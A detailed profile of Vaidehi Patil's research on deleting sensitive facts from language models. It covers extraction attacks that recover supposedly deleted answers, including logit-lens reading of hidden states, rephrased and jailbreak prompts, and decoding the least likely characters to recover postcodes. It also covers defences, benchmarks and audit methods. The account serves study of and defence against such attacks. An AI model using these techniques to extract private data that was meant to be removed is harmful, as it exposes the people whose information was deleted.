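# Vaidehi Patil and Research on Deleting Information from AI Models

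## Education, doctoral study and the move to unlearning

Vaidehi Patil is a PhD student in computer science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) who works on removing information from AI models after training. Language models absorb material their developers would rather leave out, including personal details, copyrighted text and instructions for crimes. Patil's best-known work addresses how a developer can delete one specific piece of sensitive information from a language model, and how anyone can test whether the deletion worked. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) posed both questions in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, and their tests recovered supposedly deleted facts up to 38% of the time.

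The gap they measured was still present in a controlled study described in Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026). Standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, while reworded questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

### What it means to delete a fact from a model

A language model consists mostly of a very large number of numerical values called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. When someone types a question, the model combines the words with its weights in a series of layers. Each layer produces a new set of numbers, called hidden states, and the model turns the last of these into probabilities for the next word. The model computes new hidden states for each question, but its weights stay the same. Information such as a phone number is spread across many weights, so nobody can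 delete it by finding and erasing a single entry.

Suppose a model's training data included a web page with a private person's home address. The developer could train the model to reply that it does not share personal details, and the address would seem to be gone to an ordinary user. But the weights would still encode it, and someone might extract it with an oddly worded prompt or by examining the model's hidden states. If the address had been deleted from the weights, these methods would produce the right street no more often than they would for someone whose address was never in the training data.

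To keep models from giving out sensitive or harmful information, developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Patil and colleagues objected that adversarial prompts still get through after such training, and that a model able to describe how to make a bioweapon is a problem even if it refrains from doing so. They also doubted that RLHF would satisfy a law requiring developers to remove a person's data on request, though they conceded that "deleting" has a much less settled meaning for a language model than for a database.

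Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or uses certain information, without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) gives the usual standard, which is that the changed model should match, or at least behave like, a model retrained on the same data minus the part to forget. Policy discussions sometimes use the term more broadly. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, applies it to whole AI systems as well as to models, so a filter around an unchanged model might count.

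Model editing is narrower and changes a model's weights to alter one specific behaviour, such as the answer to a single factual question. Researchers developed it to correct a model's factual errors, and Patil and colleagues used it to delete information. Most unlearning methods of the time aimed to remove the influence of a particular training example. Patil and colleagues argued that this suited the problem badly, because a question about where someone lives is harmless on its own and only the answer needs to be deleted.

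### Bombay, Chapel Hill and the internships

Patil studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay from 2017 to 2022, on a dual-degree programme that combined a Bachelor of Technology in electrical engineering with a Master of Technology in AI and data science. Patil's thesis, *Multilingual Representations for Closely Related Languages*, won the programme's dissertation award. Sunita Sarawagi of IIT Bombay and Partha Talukdar of Google Research India advised the thesis.

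Patil began a doctorate at UNC in August 2022, with a fellowship from the computer science department. Patil's adviser is Mohit Bansal, who directs the MURGe-Lab, a group working on language models and on multimodal models, which handle images or video as well as text. Bansal earned a PhD at Berkeley under Dan Klein, spent three years at the Toyota Technological Institute in Chicago and came to UNC in 2016.

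Patil's CV of April 2025 dates most of the internships. Patil spent the summers of 2020 and 2021 at Adobe Research India, working first on detecting which documents in a collection are versions of one another and then on scene graphs, described below. A paper on the 2020 project was runner-up for best paper at a 2021 conference on web information systems. In early 2022, Patil worked briefly on computer vision at AWL Japan. During the PhD, Patil worked with Amazon's Alexa team in Seattle from May to October 2023 and at Apple in Cupertino from May to August 2024. The Apple project dealt with conflicts between information encoded in a model's weights and information in a document it is given. UNC-Chapel Hill's *2 Tar Heels are 2025 Google PhD fellows* also lists an internship at Google DeepMind but gives no date.

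### From related languages to deleted facts

Patil's first papers on language models were about languages with little text online, not privacy. In zero-shot transfer, a multilingual model learns a task from labelled examples in one language and then performs it in another, but this works poorly for languages that are scarce in its training data. In 2021 the English Wikipedia had roughly 400 times as many articles as the Oriya one and 800 times as many as the Assamese.

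In *Exploiting Language Relatedness for Low Web-Resource Language Model Adaptation* (2021), Khemchandani, Mehtani and colleagues, with Patil as third author, used Hindi to help adapt a language model to related languages with little text on the web. They first rewrote text in the smaller language in Hindi's script. Then they used bilingual dictionaries to translate it word by word, which gave rough pairs of matching sentences, and trained the model to produce similar hidden states for matching words. Word-by-word translation is normally crude, but it works better between these languages because they share their word order and much of their vocabulary. Once the scripts matched, about a quarter of the distinct words in the Punjabi text also appeared in the Hindi text, compared with 7.5% for English. With 20,000 documents, the method was at least as accurate as existing methods were with 80,000.

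A year later, Patil, Talukdar and Sarawagi applied the same idea to a model's vocabulary in *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages* (2022). Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual algorithm for choosing them, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. Most of the long tokens therefore come from the languages with the most text, and words in languages with little text are split into many short pieces.

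They changed the score that decides each merge to a weighted sum of two terms. The first is the token's total frequency, as before. The second favours tokens that languages share. For each small language, it averages the token's frequency there with its frequency in whichever large language gives the highest result. The average is a generalised mean, and the designer can lower its exponent until the mean equals the smaller of the two frequencies. A token common in English but absent from Dutch then gains nothing from the second term. In their worked example, byte pair encoding adds "versity", which is frequent in English, while the new method adds "Universit", which English shares with German, Dutch and Western Frisian.

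Earlier studies had concluded that shared tokens do not matter for transfer. Patil and colleagues responded that those studies had looked at languages with plenty of text or at languages not closely enough related. When they removed all token overlap between one pair of related languages, the score for recognising names fell from 58% to 17%, and the score for classifying texts fell from 71% to 30%. The drop is strong evidence that shared tokens can matter, but several of the "small" languages in their wider experiments, including German and Spanish, were small only because the team had cut them to 20,000 documents each.

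Patil's second summer at Adobe led to GEMS, a 2023 paper on scene graphs. A scene graph records the objects in a picture and the relations between them, such as a cup on a table. GEMS starts from a small graph and proposes what else the scene might contain. *Generated Contents Enrichment* (2024), a paper on the same problem, notes that GEMS was evaluated mainly on the expanded graphs and not on images made from them.

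At UNC, Patil turned to bias in multimodal models, working with Bansal and Adyasha Maharana, another of Bansal's students, on *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization* (2023). Bias here often means a shortcut, as when a model answers "yellow" to any question about the colour of a banana without using the picture.

Patil's move to unlearning overlapped with work on other subjects, though a list of publications by year doesn't show this. The deletion preprint came out in September 2023, two months before the preprint on bias and during the Amazon internship, which produced RefineSumm, a dataset for summarising text and images together. After those papers, every paper with Patil as first author in dblp's bibliography *Vaidehi Patil*, which runs to November 2025, is about unlearning or privacy.

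### Two collaborators

Patil and Peter Hase were equal first authors of the deletion paper. Hase, who joined the UNC group in 2019, had been working on model editing for some time. In 2021 Hase and colleagues built a system that learned to edit several facts in a language model one after another. Hase explains in *Research Statement* that earlier methods had failed completely at several edits in a row, and that the team wanted an edit to carry over to paraphrases and to the logical consequences of the new fact while leaving unrelated knowledge alone. In a 2023 paper, Hase and others examined whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in editing it, and ran some simple experiments on erasing facts.

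In the deletion paper, Patil and colleagues cite those erasure experiments as a predecessor and take one of their measures, the rewrite score, from the same source. The score is the share of the desired change in an answer's probability that an edit achieved. They added an attacker who tries to recover the deleted fact.

Hase also co-authored Patil's 2024 paper on unlearning in models that handle both images and text. Hase finished a PhD that year and went to Anthropic for a residency. According to Schmidt Sciences' page *Peter Hase*, Hase is now a Senior Science Associate there and has a visiting post at Stanford.

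Elias Stengel-Eskin joined Bansal's lab as a postdoctoral researcher in 2023, after a PhD at Johns Hopkins, and became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in autumn 2025. Stengel-Eskin describes communication and collaboration among several AI agents as a central research focus. The first paper with Patil, in February 2025, introduced UPCORE, a method for limiting the damage that unlearning does to the rest of a model. Two more followed that September. One showed how agents can leak a private fact through answers that are each harmless. The other, *Generalized Correctness Models*, with Hanqi Xiao as first author, trained predictors of whether a model's answer is right. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) dealt with training a model to mislead someone who is trying to extract private information.

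Patil began working on conversations among agents after Stengel-Eskin, who already studied them, had become a co-author, but author lists cannot show whose idea it was. Stengel-Eskin and Hase also wrote about the foundations of model editing in 2024, without Patil, so Patil's collaborations with the two are more closely connected than Patil's papers suggest.

### Fellowship, workshop and present position

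Patil was lead organiser of a workshop on unlearning for generative AI, held on 18 July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver. The other organisers included Bansal and researchers from Google DeepMind and the Center for AI Safety. ICML (2025) lists talks by Hase, on unlearning as a problem of rational belief revision, and by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, known for extracting training data from language models. Amy Cyphert, a legal scholar, joined the closing panel. In ICML's *Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, the organisers repeat the 2023 preprint's criticism that methods like RLHF suppress unwanted outputs but leave the underlying knowledge open to extraction. They called for unlearning that outsiders can verify and for standard ways of evaluating it, and pointed to the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law.

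That October, Patil received a Google PhD Fellowship in machine learning and its foundations, one of 255 that Google awarded across 35 countries in 2025. Each fellowship pays up to $85,000 a year for up to two years and comes with a Google mentor. In a statement to UNC-Chapel Hill, Patil described the award as recognition of work on "machine unlearning, defenses against adversarial attacks and multiagent privacy" and expressed hope of exploring further "how large models can reason about privacy and collaborate responsibly".

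Patil's April 2025 CV gives May 2027 as the expected end of the doctorate, and Bansal still listed Patil among the lab's current PhD students in August 2026. In July 2026, Bansal announced that the double-agent paper, *Playing Along*, had been accepted for publication.

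## Whether a deleted fact can still be extracted

The final version of the deletion paper appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In it, Patil and colleagues treat deletion as a contest in which a developer edits a model to remove one fact and an attacker then tries to recover it. They call such an attempt an extraction attack and judge a deletion method by how often the attacks succeed.

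### Why a list of guesses counts as a leak

They start from the premise that a model may still contain a fact it refuses to give. They also assume that the attacker may have the model's weights, because developers publish the weights of many models. An attacker with the weights can carry out a whitebox attack, which reads the model's hidden states. In a blackbox attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a commercial chatbot.

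The last premise is that the attacker may collect B candidate answers, where B is the attack budget, and succeeds if the true answer is among them. Patil and colleagues give three cases in which a list of candidates would be enough. Someone breaking into an account can try several passwords. A harasser with several possible email addresses for one person can write to all of them. A person who asked a developer to delete a work address would hardly accept that it was gone if some method reliably produced it in a short list. Earlier studies counted an attack as successful only if it got the answer in a single attempt, which Patil and colleagues considered too strict.

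How much a list of candidate answers reveals depends on the secret. Twenty candidates are a serious leak if the secret is a phone number, but they reveal nothing about a blood type, because the list could include all eight common types.

For N deleted facts, the success rate is

AttackSuccess@B(M) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ]

where M is the edited model, yᵢ is the true answer to question i, and Cᵢ is the set of B candidates that the attacker collected for it. The term 1[yᵢ ∈ Cᵢ] equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it isn't. A developer could bring the rate to zero by wrecking the model, so they also measured how much accuracy each edit cost. They checked randomly chosen facts and "neighbouring" facts, which have the same relation and the same answer as the deleted one.

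### How the attacks work

In the paper's example, the prompt is "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in" and the deleted answer is "Spain". The edited model no longer continues the sentence with "Spain".

Both whitebox attacks use the logit lens, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It takes the calculation that turns a model's last hidden states into word probabilities and applies it to earlier layers too, which gives a ranked list of words for every layer. In the example, "Spain" ranks near the top in some middle layers, next to "Madrid" and "Catalonia", but has disappeared by the last layer.

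The Head Projection attack collects the top few words from each of several layers. On GPT-J, the main model in the experiments, it did best with the top 4 words from each of 5 layers (17 to 21), for B = 4 × 5 = 20. The Probability Delta attack collects the words whose probability rises most from one layer to the next, because a deleted answer that shows up in the middle layers must first have risen sharply. On GPT-J it took 2 words from each of 10 layers, so B was again 20.

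The blackbox attack rephrases the question. An edit that removes "Spain" after the original prompt may not remove it after "The Autonomous University of Madrid is located in the country of". Patil and colleagues had a paraphrasing model write 4 new versions of each prompt and sampled 5 answers to each version. They gave the paraphrasing model the whole sentence, including the answer, kept only versions that ended with the answer, and then cut the answer off. An attacker who didn't know the answer couldn't select prompts this way, but could write similar ones by hand.

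### Editing methods and defences

The developer must choose which weights to change and what the change should achieve. To decide which weights to change, Patil and colleagues used two popular editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. ROME treats one weight matrix, by default in layer 6 of GPT-J, as a kind of lookup table for facts and calculates a small change to it. MEMIT, designed to edit many facts at once, spreads the change over several layers (5 to 7 here).

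The usual goal of such an edit, called Empty Response, is to teach the model to answer the question with "I don't know" or a meaningless word. Patil and her coauthors mostly used "dummy", because it resisted attacks better. Fact Erasure instead lowers the probability of the true answer. Both goals concern only the model's final output, so the answer can remain in the middle layers.

Their Max-Entropy defence also changes what the logit lens shows in those layers. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the edit maximises

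−(1/|L|) Σ_ℓ Σ_y D_y^(ℓ) log D_y^(ℓ)

where L is a set of layers and D_y^(ℓ) is the probability that the logit lens gives to word y at layer ℓ. If every word is about equally likely, no answer stands out at any layer and none rises sharply between layers. Another of their defences, named after the Head Projection attack, only pushes the answer out of the top few words at each layer. For the blackbox attack, they tried erasing the fact for five paraphrases of the prompt as well as the original.

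### What the attacks recovered

GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion weights, released in 2021. The facts came from CounterFact, a set of sentences to complete, and zsRE, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Patil and colleagues kept only facts with single-token answers that GPT-J could already produce, which left 587 from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. They deleted one fact at a time.

The standard edits worked by the usual measures. ROME with Empty Response had a rewrite score above 99% and lowered accuracy on random facts by about half a point. But the attacks could still extract some deleted facts, as the CounterFact results at B = 20 show.

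| Edit | Head Projection | Probability Delta | Rephrasing | Accuracy lost on neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Empty Response | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| ROME, Fact Erasure | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| ROME, Max-Entropy | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |
| MEMIT, Empty Response | 67.1% | 72.6% | 49.3% | 1.0 point |
| MEMIT, Max-Entropy | 34.2% | 39.0% | 50.8% | 3.3 points |

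After standard ROME edits, Probability Delta recovered 37.65% of the facts, or about 221 of 587. With a single guess, it would have recovered 18% of them. The worst result for deletion was on zsRE, where Head Projection recovered 89% of the facts that MEMIT had deleted with Empty Response.

Max-Entropy cut the share of facts recovered by the Probability Delta attack from 37.65% to 2.39%, or from about 221 facts to 14. Patil and colleagues write that this did no further damage to the model's knowledge, but that is only roughly true, since the loss on neighbouring facts rose from 3.8 to 6.3 points. Max-Entropy hardly affected the rephrasing attack, which still recovered about 28% of the facts.

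Training on paraphrases also failed to stop the rephrasing attack unless the attacker used exactly the same paraphrases. Editing the model more aggressively made the attack succeed less often, but it also lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on random facts and 27.8 points on neighbouring ones. Patil and colleagues list protection against both kinds of attack as an open problem on their conference poster.

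### Is deletion "tractable but difficult"?

That is the paper's own conclusion, and the second half of it is much better supported than the first. The case for "tractable" rests mostly on Max-Entropy combined with ROME. With MEMIT, the same defence still let Probability Delta recover 39% of the CounterFact facts. On GPT2-XL, a smaller model, Probability Delta recovered 41% after ROME with Max-Entropy but only 34% after ROME with Empty Response, so the defence made extraction easier. On Llama-2-7B, Max-Entropy cut recovery by whitebox attacks from 63% to 5%, but rephrasing still recovered 53%. The 2023 preprint included a warning that defenders might always be "playing catch-up" with new attacks. The published version omits the warning, though its results still fit it.

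All three models were small and are now old, but press coverage extended the result to ChatGPT. Tech.co's *Why Deleting Your Sensitive Data From ChatGPT May Be Extremely Hard* reasoned that deletion should in theory be harder from ChatGPT because the model behind it was about 28 times the size of GPT-J. Patil and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT, and their experiments can't show whether size matters. Attacks succeeded most often on Llama-2-7B, the largest of the three, but ROME also worked less well on that model, so weaker edits could explain the difference.

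Deleting one fact at a time is probably the easiest case for the developer. A company handling thousands of requests would have to make many edits to the same model, so a finding based on single deletions may understate how hard deletion is in practice.

The choice of public facts is a bigger problem. A model that has lost the specific fact about the Autonomous University of Madrid can still infer "Spain" from the word "Madrid". Many CounterFact answers are also well-known countries, cities or languages, so a list of 20 likely words could include the right one by luck. Running the same attacks on a model that never learned the fact would control for this, but neither the paper nor its appendices include such a test. The drop to 2.39% under Max-Entropy is not a substitute, because flattening the probabilities removes lucky guesses along with traces of the deleted answer.

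### How much of a leak is guessing

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) later gauged how large this effect can be. In *Leak@k*, they asked unlearned models the same question many times and scored the most revealing of k answers. One of their benchmarks, TOFU, consists of questions about invented authors, so researchers can train one model with the authors' biographies and another without them.

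On TOFU, the model that had never seen the forgotten biographies gave at least one correct answer to 17% of the questions with one sample, 45% with 16 samples and 62% with 128. A model unlearned with NPO, a widely used method, scored 21%, 56% and 75%. Repeated sampling exposed more from the unlearned model, but the model that had never seen the biographies matched most of its score at every number of samples. These percentages don't carry over to CounterFact, which has different questions and models, but they suggest that some of the 38% was luck.

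Reisizadeh and colleagues also proposed a method called RULE. It samples answers from the model during unlearning, finds the ones that leak, and adds them to the forget set, the data whose information the developer wants to remove. After RULE, only 4% of the questions leaked within 128 samples, compared with 62% for a model that never had the information. If the standard is to match a retrained model, 4% is too low, since the RULE model avoids the right answer much more consistently than a retrained one would.

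Such avoidance can itself be a clue to the deleted fact. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on 400 made-up people, each with a birth year, blood type, Canadian postcode and social insurance number. They then applied five unlearning methods to part of the data. One of them, gradient ascent with a constraint to protect other knowledge, raises the model's error on that part. Asked for a postcode afterwards, the model typically produced nonsense. But when Hu and colleagues limited the choice to letters and digits and picked the *least* likely character at each step, they recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. The training had ranked the correct characters last, so anyone who knew the method could look for them there.

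Luck can't explain this result, because the postcode format allows millions of combinations and knowing one person's postcode doesn't help anyone guess another's. The result therefore answers two of the main objections to the 2024 experiments. One weakness is that the team had trained the model on several versions of every question so that it would memorise the answers.

Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), in *REVS*, studied private data that a model had memorized without researchers planting it. They found 288 sentences for which GPT-J completed a real email address from its training data, deleted half of the addresses at a time, and ran attacks much like those of Patil and colleagues with 100 candidates. Their editing method lowers the ranking of the two rarest tokens in each address, since an attacker needs every token. It scored 81 out of 100 for resistance to the logit-lens attack, against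 80 for an adapted version of MEMIT. However, the edits also affected addresses that the team had meant to leave alone, and the model could afterwards reproduce only 69% of them.

### Answers that stay in the hidden states

The whitebox finding has held up on newer unlearning methods. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved that a model's hidden states can still contain a secret even when its output reveals nothing about it. In its last step, a model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each word. If moving the hidden state in a certain direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, and information stored along that direction never reaches the output. The theorem limits the information that reaches the output to at most ε² times the variance of the stored signal, where ε measures how unevenly the direction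 affects the scores. The amount in the hidden state has a separate lower limit that doesn't depend on ε.

The proof shows only that this can happen. To find out whether it does, they trained a small decoder for each layer on part of the forget set and tested it on the rest. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. They found substantial leakage of this kind across three benchmarks. However, an attacker needs some of the forgotten data to train these decoders, but none to use the logit lens.

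Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models against such decoders, much as Max-Entropy targets the logit lens. They tested the models on news articles by briefly retraining them on a small part of the forgotten text. This retraining recovered 61% less verbatim text than it did from models trained with SAM, a method designed to resist such attacks, but only 19% less factual knowledge. This is some evidence that deletion is tractable but remains incomplete.

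### How to audit a deletion

Two recent surveys distinguish refusing from deleting in their definitions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks methods by whether they suppress an answer, weaken it inside the model or remove it, and places most gradient-based methods in the lowest category. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, add that removing information from a model's weights wouldn't be enough for many products, because a copy can survive in a search index, a cache or an AI agent's memory.

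Auditors have usually compared the outputs of an unlearned model with those of a model retrained without the data. In *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, Ribero (2026) explains that this test fails because it may flag even a properly retrained model. Two models trained on the same data can differ for harmless reasons, such as the number of examples processed at a time. Ribero and two collaborators instead test whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. Of the approximate unlearning methods they tried, only training the model on random labels for the forgotten data passed. Ribero cautions that the team used simplified versions of the methods.

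Nachez noted in *Machine unlearning* that Google hadn't yet validated the test on language models. The test also needs a retrained model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that retraining a large language model is generally infeasible and that outside auditors can't get the training data. Even a pass would show only that the model's outputs are closer to those of the retrained model, and the whitebox attacks found answers that the outputs didn't reveal.

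An auditor can also pursue the more modest goal of trying to prove a deletion claim false. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a statistical test for this, validated on images and Shakespeare's text, and reports that several common methods, including gradient ascent on the forget set, unlearn poorly. In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) note that a dishonest developer can fake the evidence, and that a curious auditor can learn private information about the training data even with limited access.

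In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) want developers to be able to show users that a deletion took place. The evidence would be that the model gives the forgotten answers a lower probability than the original model did, with no such drop for other data. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested provided this evidence while also forgetting thoroughly, preserving the model's abilities and producing outputs that don't reveal what the developer removed.

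Their remedy trains the model to widen that drop where it is too small, then drafts each reply with the original model and rejects drafts that the comparison flags. This improved most of the scores, but the deployed system still contains the original weights, and anyone who obtained them could extract the information as if it had never been deleted.

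## Deletion in image-and-text models and the damage it causes

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, which gives an attacker another way to recover a deleted fact. Someone looking for a private address could show the model a photo of the house and ask for the street name. If the developer has deleted the answer for that photo and that question, the attacker can reword the question, use another photo, or do both.

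In *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They applied the attacks and defences from the earlier deletion paper to these multimodal models. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024 and as a preprint in May 2025.

### How UnLOK-VQA tests deletion

Their benchmark, UnLOK-VQA, has 500 samples, each with a picture, a question and an answer. The samples come from OK-VQA, an existing set of picture questions that take outside knowledge to answer. Patil and colleagues kept only questions with single-token answers that the model already knew. In one sample, the picture shows a cat lying in a suitcase. The question is what issues someone would have bringing the suitcase on a plane, and the answer to delete is "cat".

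For each sample, the benchmark includes new pictures and questions that should still lead to the deleted answer. The easiest new picture is the original with specks of noise added. A harder one has an irrelevant object repainted, and the hardest is an image generated from a description of the original. The questions range from the original with an irrelevant opening sentence to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's restrictions. The benchmark also includes neighbouring pictures and questions whose answers the model should keep, such as "What is the cat doing?"

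Software produced all this material, and people then removed the bad samples. Human checkers approved about 75% of the rephrased material and 66% of the neighbouring material before this filtering, and over 90% afterwards.

Patil and colleagues tested LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that connects an image encoder to a language model with 7 billion weights. They deleted one fact at a time by training a small adjustment to one layer of the language model. The attacker could collect 20 candidate answers, as before. The table gives the share of deleted answers that five of the attacks recovered.

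| Defence | Head Projection attack | Probability Delta attack | New picture | New question | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | 30.0% | 29.6% | 32.0% | 39.0% | 45.5% |
| Empty Response | 77.7% | 93.0% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 78.9% |
| Max-Entropy | 18.5% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 40.2% | 43.1% |
| Head Projection defence | 3.6% | 13.3% | 5.8% | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| Fact Erasure, also trained on reworded questions | 15.9% | 19.5% | 20.3% | 23.7% | 32.2% |

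Changing both the picture and the question recovered more answers than changing either alone, except under Empty Response. This is probably because each change takes the input further from the one the developer used for the deletion. A sixth defence, which taught the model a false answer, did worse than Fact Erasure against every attack.

The best defence was Head Projection. According to the paper, it cut the success of whitebox attacks from 30% to 3.6%, but the lower figure is for the Head Projection attack, which this defence was designed to stop. An attacker with the weights could still expect to recover about one answer in eight. The Probability Delta attack recovered 13.3% of answers, and the Head Projection attack recovered 12.1% when the attacker first trained the edited model briefly on unrelated data.

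Patil and colleagues also tried editing the projector, the component that converts the image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. This was much less effective than editing the language model. With the same defence, changing both the picture and the question recovered 57.3% of the answers after edits to the projector, compared with 15.7% after edits to the language model. This suggests that the language model holds most of the information.

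They also found that a version with 13 billion weights resisted attack better, and suggested that larger models may be safer. They based this suggestion on two model sizes and one defence. In the text-only experiments, the attacks had succeeded most often on the largest model.

A more basic problem is that some of the deleted answers are visible in the pictures. A model never trained on the suitcase question could still answer "cat" from the photo. As in the text-only experiments, Patil and colleagues did not test such a model for comparison, so some of the 45.5% may come from ordinary reasoning about the image.

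Every defence that changes weights also risks damaging other knowledge. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu, Patil and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged. In models that generate images or video from text, it finds the words that bring a request close to a list of unwanted concepts, then shifts the numbers representing those words away from the concepts. Across five datasets, it reduced unsafe images by 22% compared with other methods that need no training. But the model can still produce the unwanted content, and anyone running their own copy could run it without SAFREE.

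### Why some deletions do more damage

A developer may need to delete a whole topic, such as everything about one person. The forget set then contains many facts, and the developer usually also trains the model on a retain set, examples of what it should keep. Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or ability the developer didn't mean to remove.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, looked for properties of the forget set that predict this damage. They unlearned one topic at a time and recorded the model's hidden states for the questions in each topic. Unlearning did more damage when a topic's hidden states were more widely spread. The variance of the hidden states had a correlation of −0.714 with the model's usefulness afterwards. The model's confidence in the forgotten answers had almost no correlation with the damage (−0.021).

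Topics differ in many ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that the spread causes the damage. Patil and colleagues therefore reduced the spread within each topic and checked whether the damage fell.

### How UPCORE chooses what to unlearn

UPCORE first runs each question in the forget set through the model and saves the second-to-last layer's hidden state at the question's last token.

It then scores how unusual each hidden state is with an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features until each item is alone. An unusual item takes fewer splits to separate. The score for item d is

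score(d) = 2^(−h(d)/c(n))

where h(d) is the average number of splits needed to isolate d, and c(n) is the number expected for a dataset of n items. For a topic of 400 facts, c(n) is about 11. A fact isolated after 11 splits scores about 0.5, while one isolated after 5 or 6 scores about 0.7.

In the main experiments, UPCORE drops the 10% of facts with the highest scores, and the developer then applies an ordinary unlearning method to the rest. UPCORE relies on this unlearning to make the model forget similar facts too, including the dropped ones.

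Patil and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They sorted CounterFact questions into seven topics, made one the retain set and used the other six in turn as forget sets. They did the same with TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions whose answers can be longer. On CounterFact, they used three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and refusal, which trains the model to answer "I don't know". For comparison, they also unlearned the whole forget set and a version of it with the same number of facts dropped at random.

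The next table gives the CounterFact results after ten epochs (passes through the training data) of gradient ascent. Model utility is a combined measure of knowledge the model should keep. The other scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before unlearning | Whole forget set | Random 10% dropped | UPCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set (lower is better) | 0.997 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
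| Retain set | 0.546 | 0.381 | 0.411 | 0.430 |
| Neighbouring facts | 0.820 | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.190 |
| General facts about the world | 0.872 | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.528 |
| Model utility | 0.433 | 0.182 | 0.211 | 0.350 |

Forgetting was almost equal in all three cases, but UPCORE reduced the model's utility a third as much as unlearning the whole set did. Dropping facts at random preserved much less utility than UPCORE did, so it mattered which facts were dropped, not just how many.

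The results were much worse for neighbouring facts, which are related to the deleted topic but outside it. Their score fell from 0.820 to 0.190 even with UPCORE. Deleting a topic this way would still remove most of the model's knowledge of closely related subjects.

### Why one checkpoint can mislead

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one moment in training. As unlearning continues, the model forgets more of the forget set but also loses more of its other knowledge. Two methods compared at epoch 10 could therefore differ simply because one works faster.

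Patil and colleagues therefore plotted a curve through many checkpoints. The horizontal axis shows how much the model has forgotten (1 minus its score on the forget set), and the vertical axis shows how much useful knowledge remains. The area under the curve (AUC) is larger when the model keeps more useful knowledge as it forgets.

UPCORE still has an advantage by this measure, but a smaller one. With gradient ascent on CounterFact, the AUC for model utility rose 13%, from 0.343 with the whole forget set to 0.387 with UPCORE. At epoch 10 alone, utility was nearly twice as high with UPCORE as with the whole forget set. On TriviaQA, the AUC rose only from 0.135 to 0.147. Dropping more than 10% of the facts brought no further gain of similar size, and the AUC fell slightly when 20% were dropped.

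The AUC has its own weakness, because it combines results from several checkpoints and a developer releases only one. It also penalises slow methods. Patil and colleagues attribute NPO's low AUC to the many more epochs it needed to forget. A developer choosing a method would learn more by comparing how much utility each one retains at the required level of forgetting.

### What happens to a person whose record is dropped

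Suppose several people ask a company to delete their data, and UPCORE drops one person's record as an outlier. The company would then never train the model to forget that record. This is most likely to happen to people whose records look least like the others.

In the experiments, the model forgot most of the dropped facts anyway. Their average score fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, 0.127 with refusal and 0.231 with NPO. CounterFact answers are single tokens, so these scores roughly equal the share of facts the model still got right, which was nearly one in four with NPO. When Patil and colleagues dropped facts at random, the scores were 0.022, 0.169 and 0.206, so the outliers were somewhat harder to forget with gradient ascent and NPO, but not with refusal.

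That may be acceptable when the aim is to weaken a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. It is inadequate for someone with a legal right to deletion, who needs their own record removed regardless of the average result. The company could test each dropped record afterwards and unlearn any that remained, though this would cause some extra damage.

*Confess What You Know* (2026) offers a way to estimate which omitted records a model will forget. A gradient gives the direction in which a change to the weights would most increase the model's error on some data. For one small step of gradient ascent, the increase in error on an omitted record is approximately

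η (g_F · g_D)

where η is the step size, g_F is the gradient for the forget set and g_D is the gradient for the omitted record. The model starts to forget the record if the two gradients point in similar directions. A person whose record has little in common with the others would get little benefit. But the formula covers only one step, and it may be a poor guide to a full run. In the UPCORE experiments, gradient similarity had almost no correlation (−0.020) with the damage to a general knowledge test.

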